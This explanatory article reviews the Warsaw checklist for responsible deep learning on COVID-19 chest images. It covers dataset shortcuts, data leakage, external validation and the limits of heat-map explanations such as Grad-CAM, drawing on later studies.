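# Przemysław Biecek's checklist for responsible deep learning in medical imaging

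## What did the Warsaw review examine, and how?

The Warsaw review, *Checklist for responsible deep learning modeling of medical images* (Hryniewska, Bombinski and colleagues, 2021), surveys 25 studies from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. In those studies, researchers trained deep neural networks to find signs of COVID-19 on chest images or to grade how badly the disease had affected the lungs. Six machine-learning researchers and radiologists from three Warsaw universities wrote the review, which appeared in the journal *Pattern Recognition*. They found mistakes in how the studies' researchers had collected images, built models and explained the results, and they turned those mistakes into 22 questions for anyone who builds such a model.

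### Why researchers wanted software to read chest images

The standard test for COVID-19 is RT-PCR (reverse transcription polymerase chain reaction), a laboratory method that copies the virus's genetic material from a patient's sample until it can be detected. Taking the sample is quick, but in 2020 the result could take from several hours to several days, and the patient had to stay isolated while waiting. The test also missed cases. In the preprint of the review, Hryniewska, Bombiński and colleagues (2020) cite a sensitivity of 71%, which means the test would miss 29 of every 100 infected people. These delays and errors mattered because the world had more than 32 million confirmed cases by 25 September 2020.

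Chest imaging seemed to offer a way to avoid the wait. A chest X-ray is a single flat image that takes about 15 seconds to make and costs little. With a portable machine, hospital staff can take one in the patient's isolation room. In computed tomography (CT), a computer turns X-ray measurements made all around the body into a stack of cross-sectional images. CT gives more detail, but it uses more radiation, takes 21.5 minutes on average, and requires a scanner that many places did not have.

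The team cite a study that put the sensitivity of CT as high as 98%. That figure is less impressive than it looks beside the 71%, because sensitivity counts only infected people, so a doctor who called every scan positive would score 100%. Telling COVID-19 from other viral pneumonias is harder because they can look much the same on a scan, and the team acknowledge this difficulty.

Imaging also has a bottleneck, because a technician images one patient at a time and a radiologist must then read each image, while a laboratory assistant can process many samples at once. In a talk on the same subject, *Applications of explainable artificial intelligence for COVID-19 on medical imaging*, Hryniewska gave the shortage of staff as the reason for using software. A program that could read the images would take over the radiologist's step, or at least sort the images waiting to be read.

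Later evidence weighs against replacing the laboratory test with such a program. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) found that the models it evaluated detected COVID-19 about as well as radiologists, so far as the two could be compared, and that both were less accurate than RT-PCR.

### How an image classifier works

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one of several classes. Its developers start with a collection of labeled images, such as "COVID-19" and "no COVID-19". A neural network receives each image as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic. The results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. The last layer produces a score for each class, such as 0.8 for "COVID-19" and 0.2 for "no COVID-19". The training software compares the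 scores with the label, calculates how a small change in each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It then repeats the process with more images, usually going through the whole collection many times.

The network is not given a description of a diseased lung. Training strengthens its reliance on anything in the pixels that helps predict the label, whether or not it is related to disease, so the team spent much of their effort examining where the images came from.

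A network with millions of weights can memorise its training images, so its score on those images is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. Researchers therefore divide their images into three sets. They adjust the weights on the training set, use the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and keep the test set for the final score. *COVID-19 Deep Learning Prediction Model Using Publicly Available Radiologist-Adjudicated Chest X-Ray Images* is a typical small example. It kept each image in only one of the three sets, resized every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels to fit an existing network design called ResNet-101, and reported the results on the test images.

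The simplest score is accuracy, the share of images that the model labels correctly. It can mislead when one class is rare. One collection in the Warsaw team's table of data sources, from universities in Qatar and Bangladesh, holds 21,165 X-rays, of which 3,616 show COVID-19. A model that labelled every image as negative would be 83% accurate but miss every COVID-19 case.

For this reason, many researchers also report the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of infected patients a model detects against the share of uninfected patients it wrongly flags, as the cut-off score changes. The AUC is also the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen infected patient a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one. Suppose three patients with COVID-19 receive scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two patients without it receive 0.5 and 0.2. The infected patient has the higher score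 in five of the six possible pairs of one infected and one uninfected patient, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model that labels everything negative gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is 0.5.

DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) is the standard format for medical images. A DICOM file can hold 16 bits per pixel, enough for 65,536 shades of grey, and includes details of the machine and settings that produced the image. An ordinary JPEG file has only 8 bits per pixel, or 256 shades, and lacks those details. Most of the COVID-19 collections the team examined contained images that had been converted to files of this kind. Segmentation means marking which pixels belong to a structure, such as the lungs or a patch of damaged tissue.

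### The authors and Biecek's part

Weronika Hryniewska, the first author, worked at the Faculty of Mathematics and Information Science of Warsaw University of Technology, as did Paulina Tomaszewska, Artur Przelaskowski and Przemysław Biecek. Przemysław Bombiński and Patryk Szatkowski came from the Department of Pediatric Radiology at the Medical University of Warsaw. This mix of expertise matters to the result because a programmer without radiological training could easily overlook several of the faults the team describes.

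Biecek, who works on explaining predictive models, is the last author, a place that usually goes to the senior member of the team in this kind of research. Hryniewska names him as her supervisor in her talk. Biecek writes on his personal page, *AI is broken, and we are here to fix it*, that she completed her doctorate in 2025, under the name Hryniewska-Guzik, with a thesis on deep learning models and human-oriented explanations for medical images. The Swedish research network ELLIIT lists him as a full professor at the University of Warsaw and as director of the Centre for Credible AI, which Warsaw University of Technology opened on 1 June 2025.

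In an interview with Maciej Chojnowski, Biecek said that an algorithm, like a hammer, is neither ethical nor unethical. People make the more or less ethical decisions, and he would not absolve those who create or use the tool of responsibility. He said developers weigh how many decisions they want to automate or speed up against how many mistakes they will accept. In online advertising even many mistakes are tolerable, provided they are not systematic. In health care mistakes are more serious, and he sees a problem when users assume a system is flawless while its designers know otherwise. The Warsaw team wrote their checklist for developers, though the hammer comparison does not settle how to divide blame between a developer who trained a faulty model and a hospital that relied on it.

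### The search and the 25 studies

The team searched arXiv, IEEE, Google Scholar, PubMed, Science Direct, Scopus and Web of Science between 1 and 14 August 2020, following PRISMA, a widely used standard for reporting systematic reviews. A study had to match one phrase from each of two groups. One group named the type of image ("X-ray", "radiography", "CT" or "computed tomography"). The other paired COVID-19 with a word for explanation, as in "explainable COVID-19", "interpretable COVID-19" or "transparent COVID-19". The team accepted any study in English, including preprints (papers posted before peer review).

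The team found 27 works in databases and 4 more in the reference lists of other papers. They dropped 6 that were off topic or contained no explanation of the model, and kept 25. Their flow diagram starts from the 27 database works, all of which the team read in full, so it does not show how many search results they had already set aside. The search phrases may also have been too narrow. If a database treated "explainable COVID-19" as an exact phrase, that search would have missed a paper on "explainable deep learning for COVID-19".

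On 26 February 2021, the team checked which of the preprints had since appeared in peer-reviewed journals and reread those for changes. By then, 12 of the papers were journal articles and 13 were preprints. This recheck is the only clear difference that matters between versions of the review. The team posted the review's first preprint on 11 December 2020, before the recheck, and the third on 23 April 2021, after it. The journal version has the same title and the same six authors in the same order.

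The 25 studies did not all set their models the same task, as the team's classification of them makes plain.

| Task | What the model had to decide | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes | COVID-19 or not | 12 |
| Three classes | no pneumonia, other pneumonia, or COVID-19 | 9 |
| Four classes | normal, bacterial pneumonia, and two further classes that varied | 3 |
| Five classes | normal, pneumonia, virus, bacteria, or COVID-19 | 1 |
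| Several disease labels at once | for example pneumonia, viral pneumonia and COVID-19 together | 1 |
| Severity grade | how much of the lungs the disease affected | 2 |
| Types of abnormality | which of 18 findings, such as fluid or collapsed tissue, are present | 1 |

Four studies tried different numbers of classes, so each counts in more than one row. One study appears in the classification only for its segmentation.

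These differences make it unsafe to rank the studies by their headline scores. Random guessing is right half the time with two equally common classes and a fifth of the time with five. The classes also differ among the three four-class studies. Two separated COVID-19 from other viral pneumonia. The third had a single class for viral pneumonia and one for tuberculosis, because its authors considered COVID-19 too hard to distinguish from other viral infections. That model cannot diagnose COVID-19, though its classes may better reflect what the images can show.

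The severity studies came closer to what radiologists do. In one, each lung was divided into four horizontal parts, and each part scored 1 point if it contained any lesion and 0 if it did not. A total of 0 counted as normal, 1–2 as mild, 3–5 as moderate and 6–8 as severe. The "normal" group consisted of patients with a positive RT-PCR test whose X-rays looked clear to an expert, so a person or machine reading the X-rays is likely to miss them. The other study used three parts for each lung and a four-grade scale for each part. The Warsaw team point out that three parts match both the structure of the lungs and common radiological practice.

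Seven of the 25 studies used segmentation. Five isolated the lungs to keep the background out of the model's input, and three outlined the lesions (one study did both). The Warsaw team hold that only radiologists can draw trustworthy outlines of lesions, and they object to two studies that used automatic tools instead. Drawing by hand is slow and expensive, and the annotators have to agree with one another, but the outlines give researchers a reference for checking a model's explanations.

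### What the selection allows

An explanation, in this field, shows which parts of an image most affected a model's output, usually as a heat map laid over the image. *COVID-Net*, one of the 25 studies, illustrates why researchers added one. It applied an explanation method called GSInquire to several X-rays of COVID-19 patients and found that the most influential areas lay mainly within the lungs. It concluded that its network was not relying on text symbols or on marks outside the body.

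Because the search required an explanation of this kind, the 25 studies are a small and specific part of the research on COVID-19 imaging. The team considered the sample large enough to be representative, which is doubtful because they selected it by keyword in two weeks of August 2020, when images of COVID-19 patients were still scarce. If 10 of the 25 had a fault, for example, that would not mean that 40% of all COVID-19 imaging models had it.

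The team had no comparison group of papers without explanations, so they could not tell whether the faults were as common in the rest of the literature. Plausibly they were at least as common there, since Hryniewska and colleagues remark that there were still few results on the use of explanation methods for COVID-19 images, and researchers who did use them had taken a step that others skipped. But adding a heat map with existing software takes far less work than tracing where thousands of images came from, so a researcher may well add the map and neglect the tracing.

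The checklist depends less on the sample of studies than a percentage calculated from it would. To justify a question about, for instance, including children's X-rays in a data set for adults, the team needed to show that competent researchers had made that mistake, and 12 of the 25 studies had passed peer review by the time of the recheck.

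## Did the models learn the disease or the dataset?

A network can score well on its test images without learning anything about COVID-19 if the images of infected people differ from the others in some way unrelated to the infection. In 2020 they usually differed in this way. Most of the 25 studies used public collections, and researchers often took images of infected patients from one collection and images of everyone else from another.

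### Faults in the images

Across the 20 studies that reported full counts, Hryniewska and colleagues give a median of only 250 COVID-19 images, and the smallest study had 58. Some studies used far more images of other kinds, including one with 99 COVID-19 images out of 18,529.

Five of the sources the team list hold DICOM files, and only one of those, from Brescia in Italy, has COVID-19 cases. Some images in the other COVID-19 collections were taken from scientific papers. CT scanners measure density in Hounsfield units, and software displays a chosen range of those units as shades of grey. For lungs, the team ask for a range 1,500 units wide, centred on −600. Three studies contained CT images with a different range, in which the lungs are hard or impossible to see.

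One study's X-ray set appeared to include CT images, and two of the public collections mixed the two types. The team also judged that 10 of the 15 collections they assessed had images in the wrong class. Usually, a patient with several abnormalities had only one label, though some X-rays labelled as pneumonia showed nothing abnormal. The count is rough because the team describes two collections as mislabelled in the text but marks them as correct in the table.

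### How a fault becomes a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a given dataset but is not a sign of the disease. The projection of an X-ray, the direction in which the beam crosses the chest, is a good example because it looks harmless.

For a posterior-anterior (PA) image, the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front, to a detector in front of the chest. Patients who are too ill to stand usually have an anterior-posterior (AP) image taken in bed, with the beam entering through the front. The heart is then further from the detector and casts a larger shadow because the beam spreads out.

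Now suppose that most of the COVID-19 images come from intensive care and most of the others from people who walked into a clinic. The COVID-19 images are then mostly AP and the others mostly PA. Weights that respond to a large heart shadow help reduce the error, so training strengthens them. The trained model does well on test images from the same collections, but on a ward where every patient is in bed, it would flag nearly everyone. It would also tend to miss infected people who are well enough to stand.

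Hryniewska and colleagues accept that hospitals cannot take every X-ray in one projection. They ask researchers to record each image's projection and check whether projection biases the model. Six of the 14 X-ray collections they assessed did not list the projection for every image, so researchers using those six could not run this check.

Age can work the same way. One popular collection of healthy and pneumonia X-rays comes from a children's hospital in Guangzhou, and all its patients were one to five years old. Five of the 25 studies used it. So did 16 of 62 COVID-19 imaging studies from January to early October 2020, which used the children as a control group, often without mentioning their ages. The COVID-19 patients were mostly adults. A small child's heart and bones are shaped differently from an adult's, and the child's hands are often above the head. A network can therefore separate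 "COVID-19" from "normal" by telling adults from young children, and would then be likely to classify a healthy adult as infected.

### Data leakage is a different fault

Data leakage occurs when researchers train a model on information they should have kept for the test. This usually happens when some of a patient's images are in the training set and others are in the test set. The model can memorise that patient's ribs or scars together with the label, then get the test image right by recognising the person.

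The COVID-CT collection, for example, has 349 COVID-19 images from 216 patients. Suppose that 133 patients have two images each and 83 have one, and that a researcher puts a random fifth of the images, 70 of them, into the test set. (This split is invented and doesn't describe any study.) About 53 of the 70 will belong to patients with two images, and for about 43 of those the other image will be in the training set, so for most of its test images the network will have already trained on an image of the same patient, labeled with the correct answer.

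Leaks come from how researchers split the data, so they can prevent them by assigning all of a patient's images to the same set. This doesn't remove shortcuts, which come from how they collected the data. If all the infected patients come from one hospital, that hospital's text marker will appear in both training and test images, however carefully the researchers divide the patients.

Without using either term, Hryniewska and colleagues warn that a model may learn to recognise which database an image comes from. They note that even slightly darker images could be enough to identify a collection. They do not discuss splitting the data by patient, which is a gap in a review meant to catch common mistakes.

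### Recognising the source without the lungs

In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) hid the lungs in X-rays to measure how easily a network could recognise which database an image came from. They used four collections: two large American ones from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Stanford, the Guangzhou children's X-rays, and a GitHub repository that was then the main public source of COVID-19 images, with 144 frontal X-rays.

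They shrank each image until its shorter side was 360 pixels and placed a black square of up to 300 pixels over the centre, which covered most of the lungs. Then they trained AlexNet, a fairly simple network design from 2012, to identify which collection an image came from. The AUC for each pair of collections ranged from 0.92 to 0.999, but would have been close to 0.5 if the collections had looked alike outside the lungs. Evening out the contrast and cropping the images made little difference.

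In a second experiment, Maguolo and Nanni trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from two of the three other collections, then tested whether it could separate them from the third. The AUC dropped to 0.68 with the NIH images left out of training and 0.62 with Stanford's. With the children left out, it was 0.36 or 0.42, depending on whether they grouped the COVID-19 images by the doctor who uploaded them or by patient. A value below 0.5 means the network usually ranked the children's X-rays as more likely to show COVID-19 than the real cases. It had learned what the two American collections looked like and classified nearly everything else as COVID-19.

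The black square covered the lungs in this experiment too, so the low values don't measure how well a network can read lungs. The first experiment matters more because most papers of the time took all their COVID-19 images from that one repository. A network that can identify the repository from the edges of an image can label those images as COVID-19 without using the lungs.

### The University of Washington audit

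This left open whether models built like the published ones relied on the shortcut. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained such models to find out in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first data set was built in the common way, with 408 COVID-19 X-rays from the GitHub repository and 112,120 others from the NIH. They describe this as near "worst-case confounding", because every systematic difference between the two sources matches the diagnosis exactly. In the second data set, infected and uninfected patients both came from the Valencia region of Spain.

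Models trained on the first set did well on held-out images from that set but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. The Allen School, the university's school of computer science, reports this as accuracy "reduced by half". The preprint's wording is safer because, with two equally common classes, a model whose accuracy fell from 96% to 48% would do slightly worse than random guessing.

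Models trained on the Spanish set also did badly elsewhere, which surprised the researchers, who had expected images from a single region to offer fewer shortcuts. They tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks had the same problem, and so did models tested only on COVID-19 cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so infected patients with clear lungs did not fully explain the drop.

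DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images, which gave stronger evidence than the drop in score. X-rays carry a small marker, often a letter, showing left or right, and its style differed between the sources. They swapped the markers between the X-rays of one infected and one uninfected patient. The model's log odds of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, also raised the odds.

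These demonstrations use a few images and do not measure how much of a model's score comes from markers. They show that a mark with no medical meaning could change the result. The models may well have used some real signs of disease too, though DeGrave and colleagues conclude that these account for a minority of the performance.

The harm to patients was probably small. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such models was likely "rare or nonexistent", since doctors relied on the laboratory test. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, though it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

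### Does cutting out the background help?

If the problem is at the edges of the image, an obvious remedy is to remove everything except the lungs. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, tested this on 2,678 X-rays from eight sources, keeping all of each patient's images in the same set. They report F1, a score that combines the share of cases a model detects with the share of its alarms that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect model.

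Removing the background lowered the best F1 for COVID-19 from 0.94 to 0.83, so some of the original score had evidently come from outside the lungs. Teixeira and colleagues suspect that the networks relied on notes such as "AP Portable", which hospital staff put on images from the mobile machines used for very ill patients. But when the researchers trained networks to identify the source of an image, removing the background lowered F1 only from about 0.93 to 0.78, so the networks could still often identify the source from the lungs alone.

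They also trained on COVID-19 images from one repository and tested on those from two others, then did the reverse. With segmented lungs, this gave an average F1 of 0.74 and an AUC of 0.9. These scores are weak evidence that the networks learned the disease, because nearly all the uninfected patients in both the training and test sets came from the same American pneumonia collection. A network that only recognised that collection would have scored well.

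*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) explains that segmentation falls short because of contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine and its software. Both affect every pixel of the lungs, so cutting away the rest of the image doesn't remove them.

To find such differences, Zhang and colleagues built what they call shortcut detectives. They randomly split 46,894 normal X-rays from a Boston hospital into two halves, changed the contrast or sharpness of one half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Because neither half showed any disease, the network could learn only the difference in contrast or sharpness. They checked that it scored about 0.5 on COVID-19 data without the difference and 1.0 once they had added it. On COVIDx, the public collection assembled for COVID-Net, the detectives separated infected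 from uninfected patients with an AUC of 0.84 from sharpness and 0.81 from contrast, though they had not been trained on COVID-19 labels. On three collections assembled by medical professionals, they did little better than chance.

Zhang and colleagues also trained two COVID-19 models on datasets of similar size. One used COVIDx, and the other used images from Henry Ford Health in the United States, taken of infected and uninfected patients at the same hospitals in the same months.

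| Training data | AUC on images from the same collection | AUC on three outside collections |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57–0.61 |
| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.75–0.79 |

The model that looked perfect performed close to chance on data from elsewhere, while the one that looked mediocre kept its score. The two collections differ in more than contrast and sharpness, so the table does not isolate the effect of those two factors. But the results are a strong reason to collect data on both groups of patients in the same place, which helped far more here than segmentation did for Teixeira and colleagues. They also suggest that 0.78 is closer than 1.00 to what a network can achieve on chest X-rays of typical hospital patients.

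A model's reported accuracy depends on how severe the test cases are. Maguolo and Nanni cite a Spanish model that was 97% accurate on severe cases, 88% on moderate ones and 66% on mild ones. A dataset with few mild cases will make almost any model look more accurate.

### Who tested on outside data?

External validation means testing a model on data from a source that supplied none of its training data. Hryniewska and colleagues found that only 2 of the 12 journal articles did this. Cross-validation was more common. Researchers split their data into, say, five parts and train five times, testing on a different held-out part each time. This makes good use of scarce images, but all the parts share the same shortcuts, so the average score can be misleadingly high. The Warsaw team call external validation the most trustworthy method.

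The wider literature was not much better. The 62 studies from 2020 mentioned above all documented their methods well enough for others to repeat them, but 48 had only internal validation. In one of the others, the supposedly external data set included collections used in training. This mistake is easy to make because people combined public collections, renamed them and shared them again. None of the models in the 62 studies was fit for clinical use.

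An external test can still overestimate how well a model detects disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray's projection as well at new hospitals as at those that supplied the training data. If the sickest patients everywhere are X-rayed in bed, usually in the AP projection, a model that relies on projection will pass a test at another hospital. It is safer to score AP and PA images separately, which is possible only if someone recorded the projection.

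### Are current models any better?

The problem also occurs outside COVID-19 imaging. When a lung collapses, doctors often put a drain into the chest, and the drain shows on later X-rays. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, found that a model detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.85 when the affected patients had drains and 0.77 when they had none, as is the case for patients who still need a diagnosis.

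Newer models learn from many more images, and some also learn from written reports. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined one of these. They attached small classifiers to successive layers of MedCLIP's image network to track how its confidence developed. The gap between patients with and without drains was small (0.840 against 0.812), but confidence rose in the late layers in a pattern that earlier work had linked to objects in one part of the image. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, and the results for different scanners are based on very few cases.

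Their findings about the data are harder to dispute. In PadChest, a Spanish collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays, they found a picture of a skull labelled with lung diseases. In the NIH collection, they found a blank grey image, and of five images they inspected with the label "no drain", three showed drains. Both collections were among the sources for the 2020 studies.

*RoentMod* (2025) describes a more direct test, which used an image generator to add one abnormality to a normal X-ray and checked whether a model's scores for other abnormalities changed. The scores changed in every model tested, including two large general-purpose ones. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the score for a hernia, and it is hard to see a medical reason for that. Some of the changes may be reasonable, since certain conditions occur together, and the generator may have altered more than its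 users intended.

Testing habits have changed slowly. Fahad, Sadib and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, reviewed 24 studies from 2020 to 2025 and found that internal validation still dominated. Their review is weak evidence about the field as a whole because it is small and loosely edited, and it is labelled systematic in the title but a mini review in the methods section. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* offers free software that checks large collections and picks out images for a person to inspect before training.

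In the most careful recent external test, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH images and tested them on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. One network's average AUC fell from 0.857 on NIH images to 0.824 on Stanford images, measured over the findings the two collections share. Over the findings shared with Hanoi, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because the Vietnamese labels came from five radiologists and were more accurate. The drop at Stanford was much smaller than the drop for the COVID-19 models, which fits with training data in which sick and healthy patients came from the same hospital.

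A model needs a cut-off to turn its score into a yes or a no, and Chapagai and colleagues kept the cut-offs that had worked on the NIH images. At Stanford, the network still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs well above those without, with an AUC over 0.82, but nearly all the scores had moved below the cut-off. It detected under 1% of cases, or about one patient in 121, down from 42%.

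## Can a heat map show that a model is looking at the disease?

All 25 studies included an explanation of their model, and a good explanation should expose a shortcut before anyone relies on the model. If a heat map is brightest over a hospital's text marker, something is clearly wrong, but a map that is brightest over the lungs is harder to interpret.

### Two ways to explain an image model

The explanation methods in the review are all post hoc, meaning that researchers apply them to an already trained network. Hryniewska and colleagues divide them into two families.

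Methods in the first family alter the image and record how the model's output changes. Occlusion covers one patch at a time, and a patch counts as important if covering it lowers the COVID-19 score. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) divides the image into irregular patches of similar pixels, hides many random combinations of them, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the score from the patches left visible. The weights show how much each patch matters. Both methods work with any model because they need only its inputs and outputs. But in two of the three studies that used LIME, some patches included both lung and chest wall, so a large weight could not show which of the two had mattered.

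Methods in the second family trace signals through the network. A saliency map shows how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score, but in large networks these maps are noisy. Class activation mapping (CAM) uses feature maps, coarse grids of numbers that record how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the image. It works only on networks whose last layers have a particular structure. Grad-CAM combines feature maps with gradients and doesn't need that structure. Researchers used it in 12 of the 25 studies, more than any other method, perhaps because the colourful maps are easy to produce and look easy to read.

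### A Grad-CAM map worked out by hand

The value of a Grad-CAM map at position (u, v) is

L(u, v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u, v))

Here Aₖ(u, v) is the value of feature map k at position (u, v). The weight αₖ measures how fast the class score rises as the values in map k rise, averaged over all positions. Taking the maximum with 0 removes negative values, so the result shows only evidence for the class.

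In an invented example, a network has two feature maps, each a two-by-two grid. Raising the values in map 1 raises the COVID-19 score (α₁ = 0.5), and raising those in map 2 lowers it (α₂ = −0.25).

| Position | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Top right | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

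Software then stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it, with the top left brightest. Real grids are finer than this, but coarser than the smooth colours make them look. In the convolutional network that Chapagai and colleagues trained, a 320 by 320 pixel X-ray becomes a 10 by 10 grid, so each cell stands for a block 32 pixels wide. The Warsaw team want highlights to match a radiologist's marking to the pixel, which Grad-CAM cannot do on such a grid, however good the model is.

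The weighted sums in the table add up to 2.5. In many networks, including that one, this total is exactly the class score minus a constant. The map therefore spreads the score over the image and contains no independent evidence that the score is right.

### What the radiologists saw

The Warsaw team's radiologists found four faulty examples in the published explanations. In the first, the highlights lay on the collarbones, shoulder blades and soft tissue outside the lungs. In the second, the highlights missed the lesions, which a radiologist had marked with arrows for the review. In the third, the map covered the whole image, so nobody could tell which features had affected the prediction. The study's text also described a different method from the one pictured. In the fourth, the X-ray was so blurred that the hospital should have retaken it.

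Only the first two reveal much about a model. The third may reflect a method poorly suited to the network, and the fourth is a failure to check the data.

Researchers consulted radiologists about the model in 7 of the 25 studies, and radiologists validated the explanations in only 3. Most of the others printed a row of coloured images without assessing them, and the colours often hid the lung tissue a reader needs to see. Hryniewska and colleagues conclude that explanations without a radiologist are "just an illusion of validation". They ask for the plain image beside each map and for comments that name the structures and lesions involved.

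It is fair to want a radiologist to check the heat maps, since a programmer who cannot recognise a lesion cannot tell whether a map marks one. But a radiologist's approval does not guarantee that the validation is sound. In one study covered by the review, the map marked the lesion correctly and the model's prediction was still wrong. Hryniewska and colleagues cite the same study as an example of well-prepared interpretation.

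A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not what about that part influenced it. Suppose it highlights damaged tissue low in the right lung. The network may have responded to the damage, to a cable lying across it, or to the sharpness of the image. The highlight could look the same in all three cases, and a radiologist would approve it each time, so approval shows only that the location is plausible. Disagreement is more informative and can give good reason to reject a model. A highlight on the shoulder blades, for example, is hard to reconcile with detecting pneumonia.

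### Measuring the overlap

The Warsaw team also suggested scoring heat maps numerically by adapting intersection over union (IoU), which researchers had used to evaluate explanations of text models. IoU is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. If a radiologist outlines 400 pixels, the map highlights 600, and 200 are in both, the regions cover 400 + 600 − 200 = 800 pixels and the IoU is 200/800 = 0.25.

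IoU can be a harsh measure. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui et al., 2021) shows a map with an IoU of only 0.078 whose brightest point lies inside the fluid that radiologists had outlined. The paper therefore also reports a hit rate, the share of maps whose brightest point falls inside the outline.

There is also no agreed passing score. *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* reports a mean IoU of 0.82 on only 20 images. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* reports 0.08 for microscope images of cancer, yet calls its maps "compelling evidence" that the model had learned real signs of disease.

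A score also needs a baseline, because a disease tends to appear in similar places across patients. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, averaged the marked areas from their training and validation images into one mask and applied it to every test patient, regardless of the patient's own X-ray. For pneumonia, this mask located the disease better than seven of the eight explanation methods they tested, including Grad-CAM. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) used displaced copies of the marked boxes as a baseline, which radiologists beat but the models' outputs did not.

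### Controlled tests

Saporta and colleagues compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew outlines to show how well people agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its average overlap with the reference outlines (IoU) was 26.6% lower than the three radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. It did worst on small, scattered or irregular abnormalities. On consolidation, the dense shadowing that is one of the signs of COVID-19, its IoU was 56.1% higher than the radiologists', so the average may understate how well it works for COVID-19. Saporta and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether a poor score comes from the model or from the explanation method.

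Other evidence also favours Grad-CAM. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of five radiologists. On one measure, Grad-CAM's maps matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as the radiologists matched one another.

A heat map can highlight the same areas a radiologist would without reflecting what the model learned, as a second test by Arun and colleagues shows. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. If a map hardly changes when this happens, it cannot be explaining what the network learned. Grad-CAM passed the test, but XRAI, the method that had located disease best, failed on both of their datasets. Choosing a method by its overlap with experts' markings would therefore have led a researcher to one that was largely insensitive to the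 model's training.

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a heat map can be used to detect that a particular prediction is wrong. For each positive prediction, they divided the share of the highlighting that fell inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies. A ratio of 1 means the highlighting is no denser inside the chest than outside it. The convolutional network's median ratio was between 1.55 and 1.67 at all three sites, for both true and false positives. They then used AUC to compare how well this ratio and the network's confidence separated true positives from false ones.

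| Test site | AUC from the map | AUC from the network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Adding the heat map to a confidence-based detector raised the AUC by at most 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the detector worse. Among NIH results with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong. In Hanoi, more concentrated maps went with correct results, so a rule fitted to the NIH data predicted errors in the wrong direction there. The researchers explain that a confident false alarm comes from what looks like strong evidence of a disease, which usually lies in the chest too.

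No radiologist judged the maps in this part of the study, and one might notice more than whether the highlighting falls inside the chest. Still, the study is strong evidence that a highlight in the right region is not a sign that the model's answer is right.

### The case against explanations, and a reply

Some critics oppose relying on such explanations in health care at all. Babic and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, point out that the opaque model still makes the decision, even if a second model is used to explain it afterwards. Users may wrongly believe they understand the decision, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, accept that explanations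 can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour. They reject using them to judge its answer for one patient, because users too often have to rely on intuition to decide whether an explanation makes sense.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply that every technology can fail and that misuse calls for training. They note that researchers often misuse p-values, yet nobody abandons significance tests for that reason. They also see no need to choose between explaining a model and testing it in clinical trials, since an explanation could expose an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial.

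They acknowledge that their defence is weakest for images. A doctor knows what it means when an explanation highlights a patient's glucose level, but when it highlights part of an image, nobody knows whether the model detected the same thing there that the doctor sees. For medical imaging, their defence mainly supports developers using explanations to look for faults.

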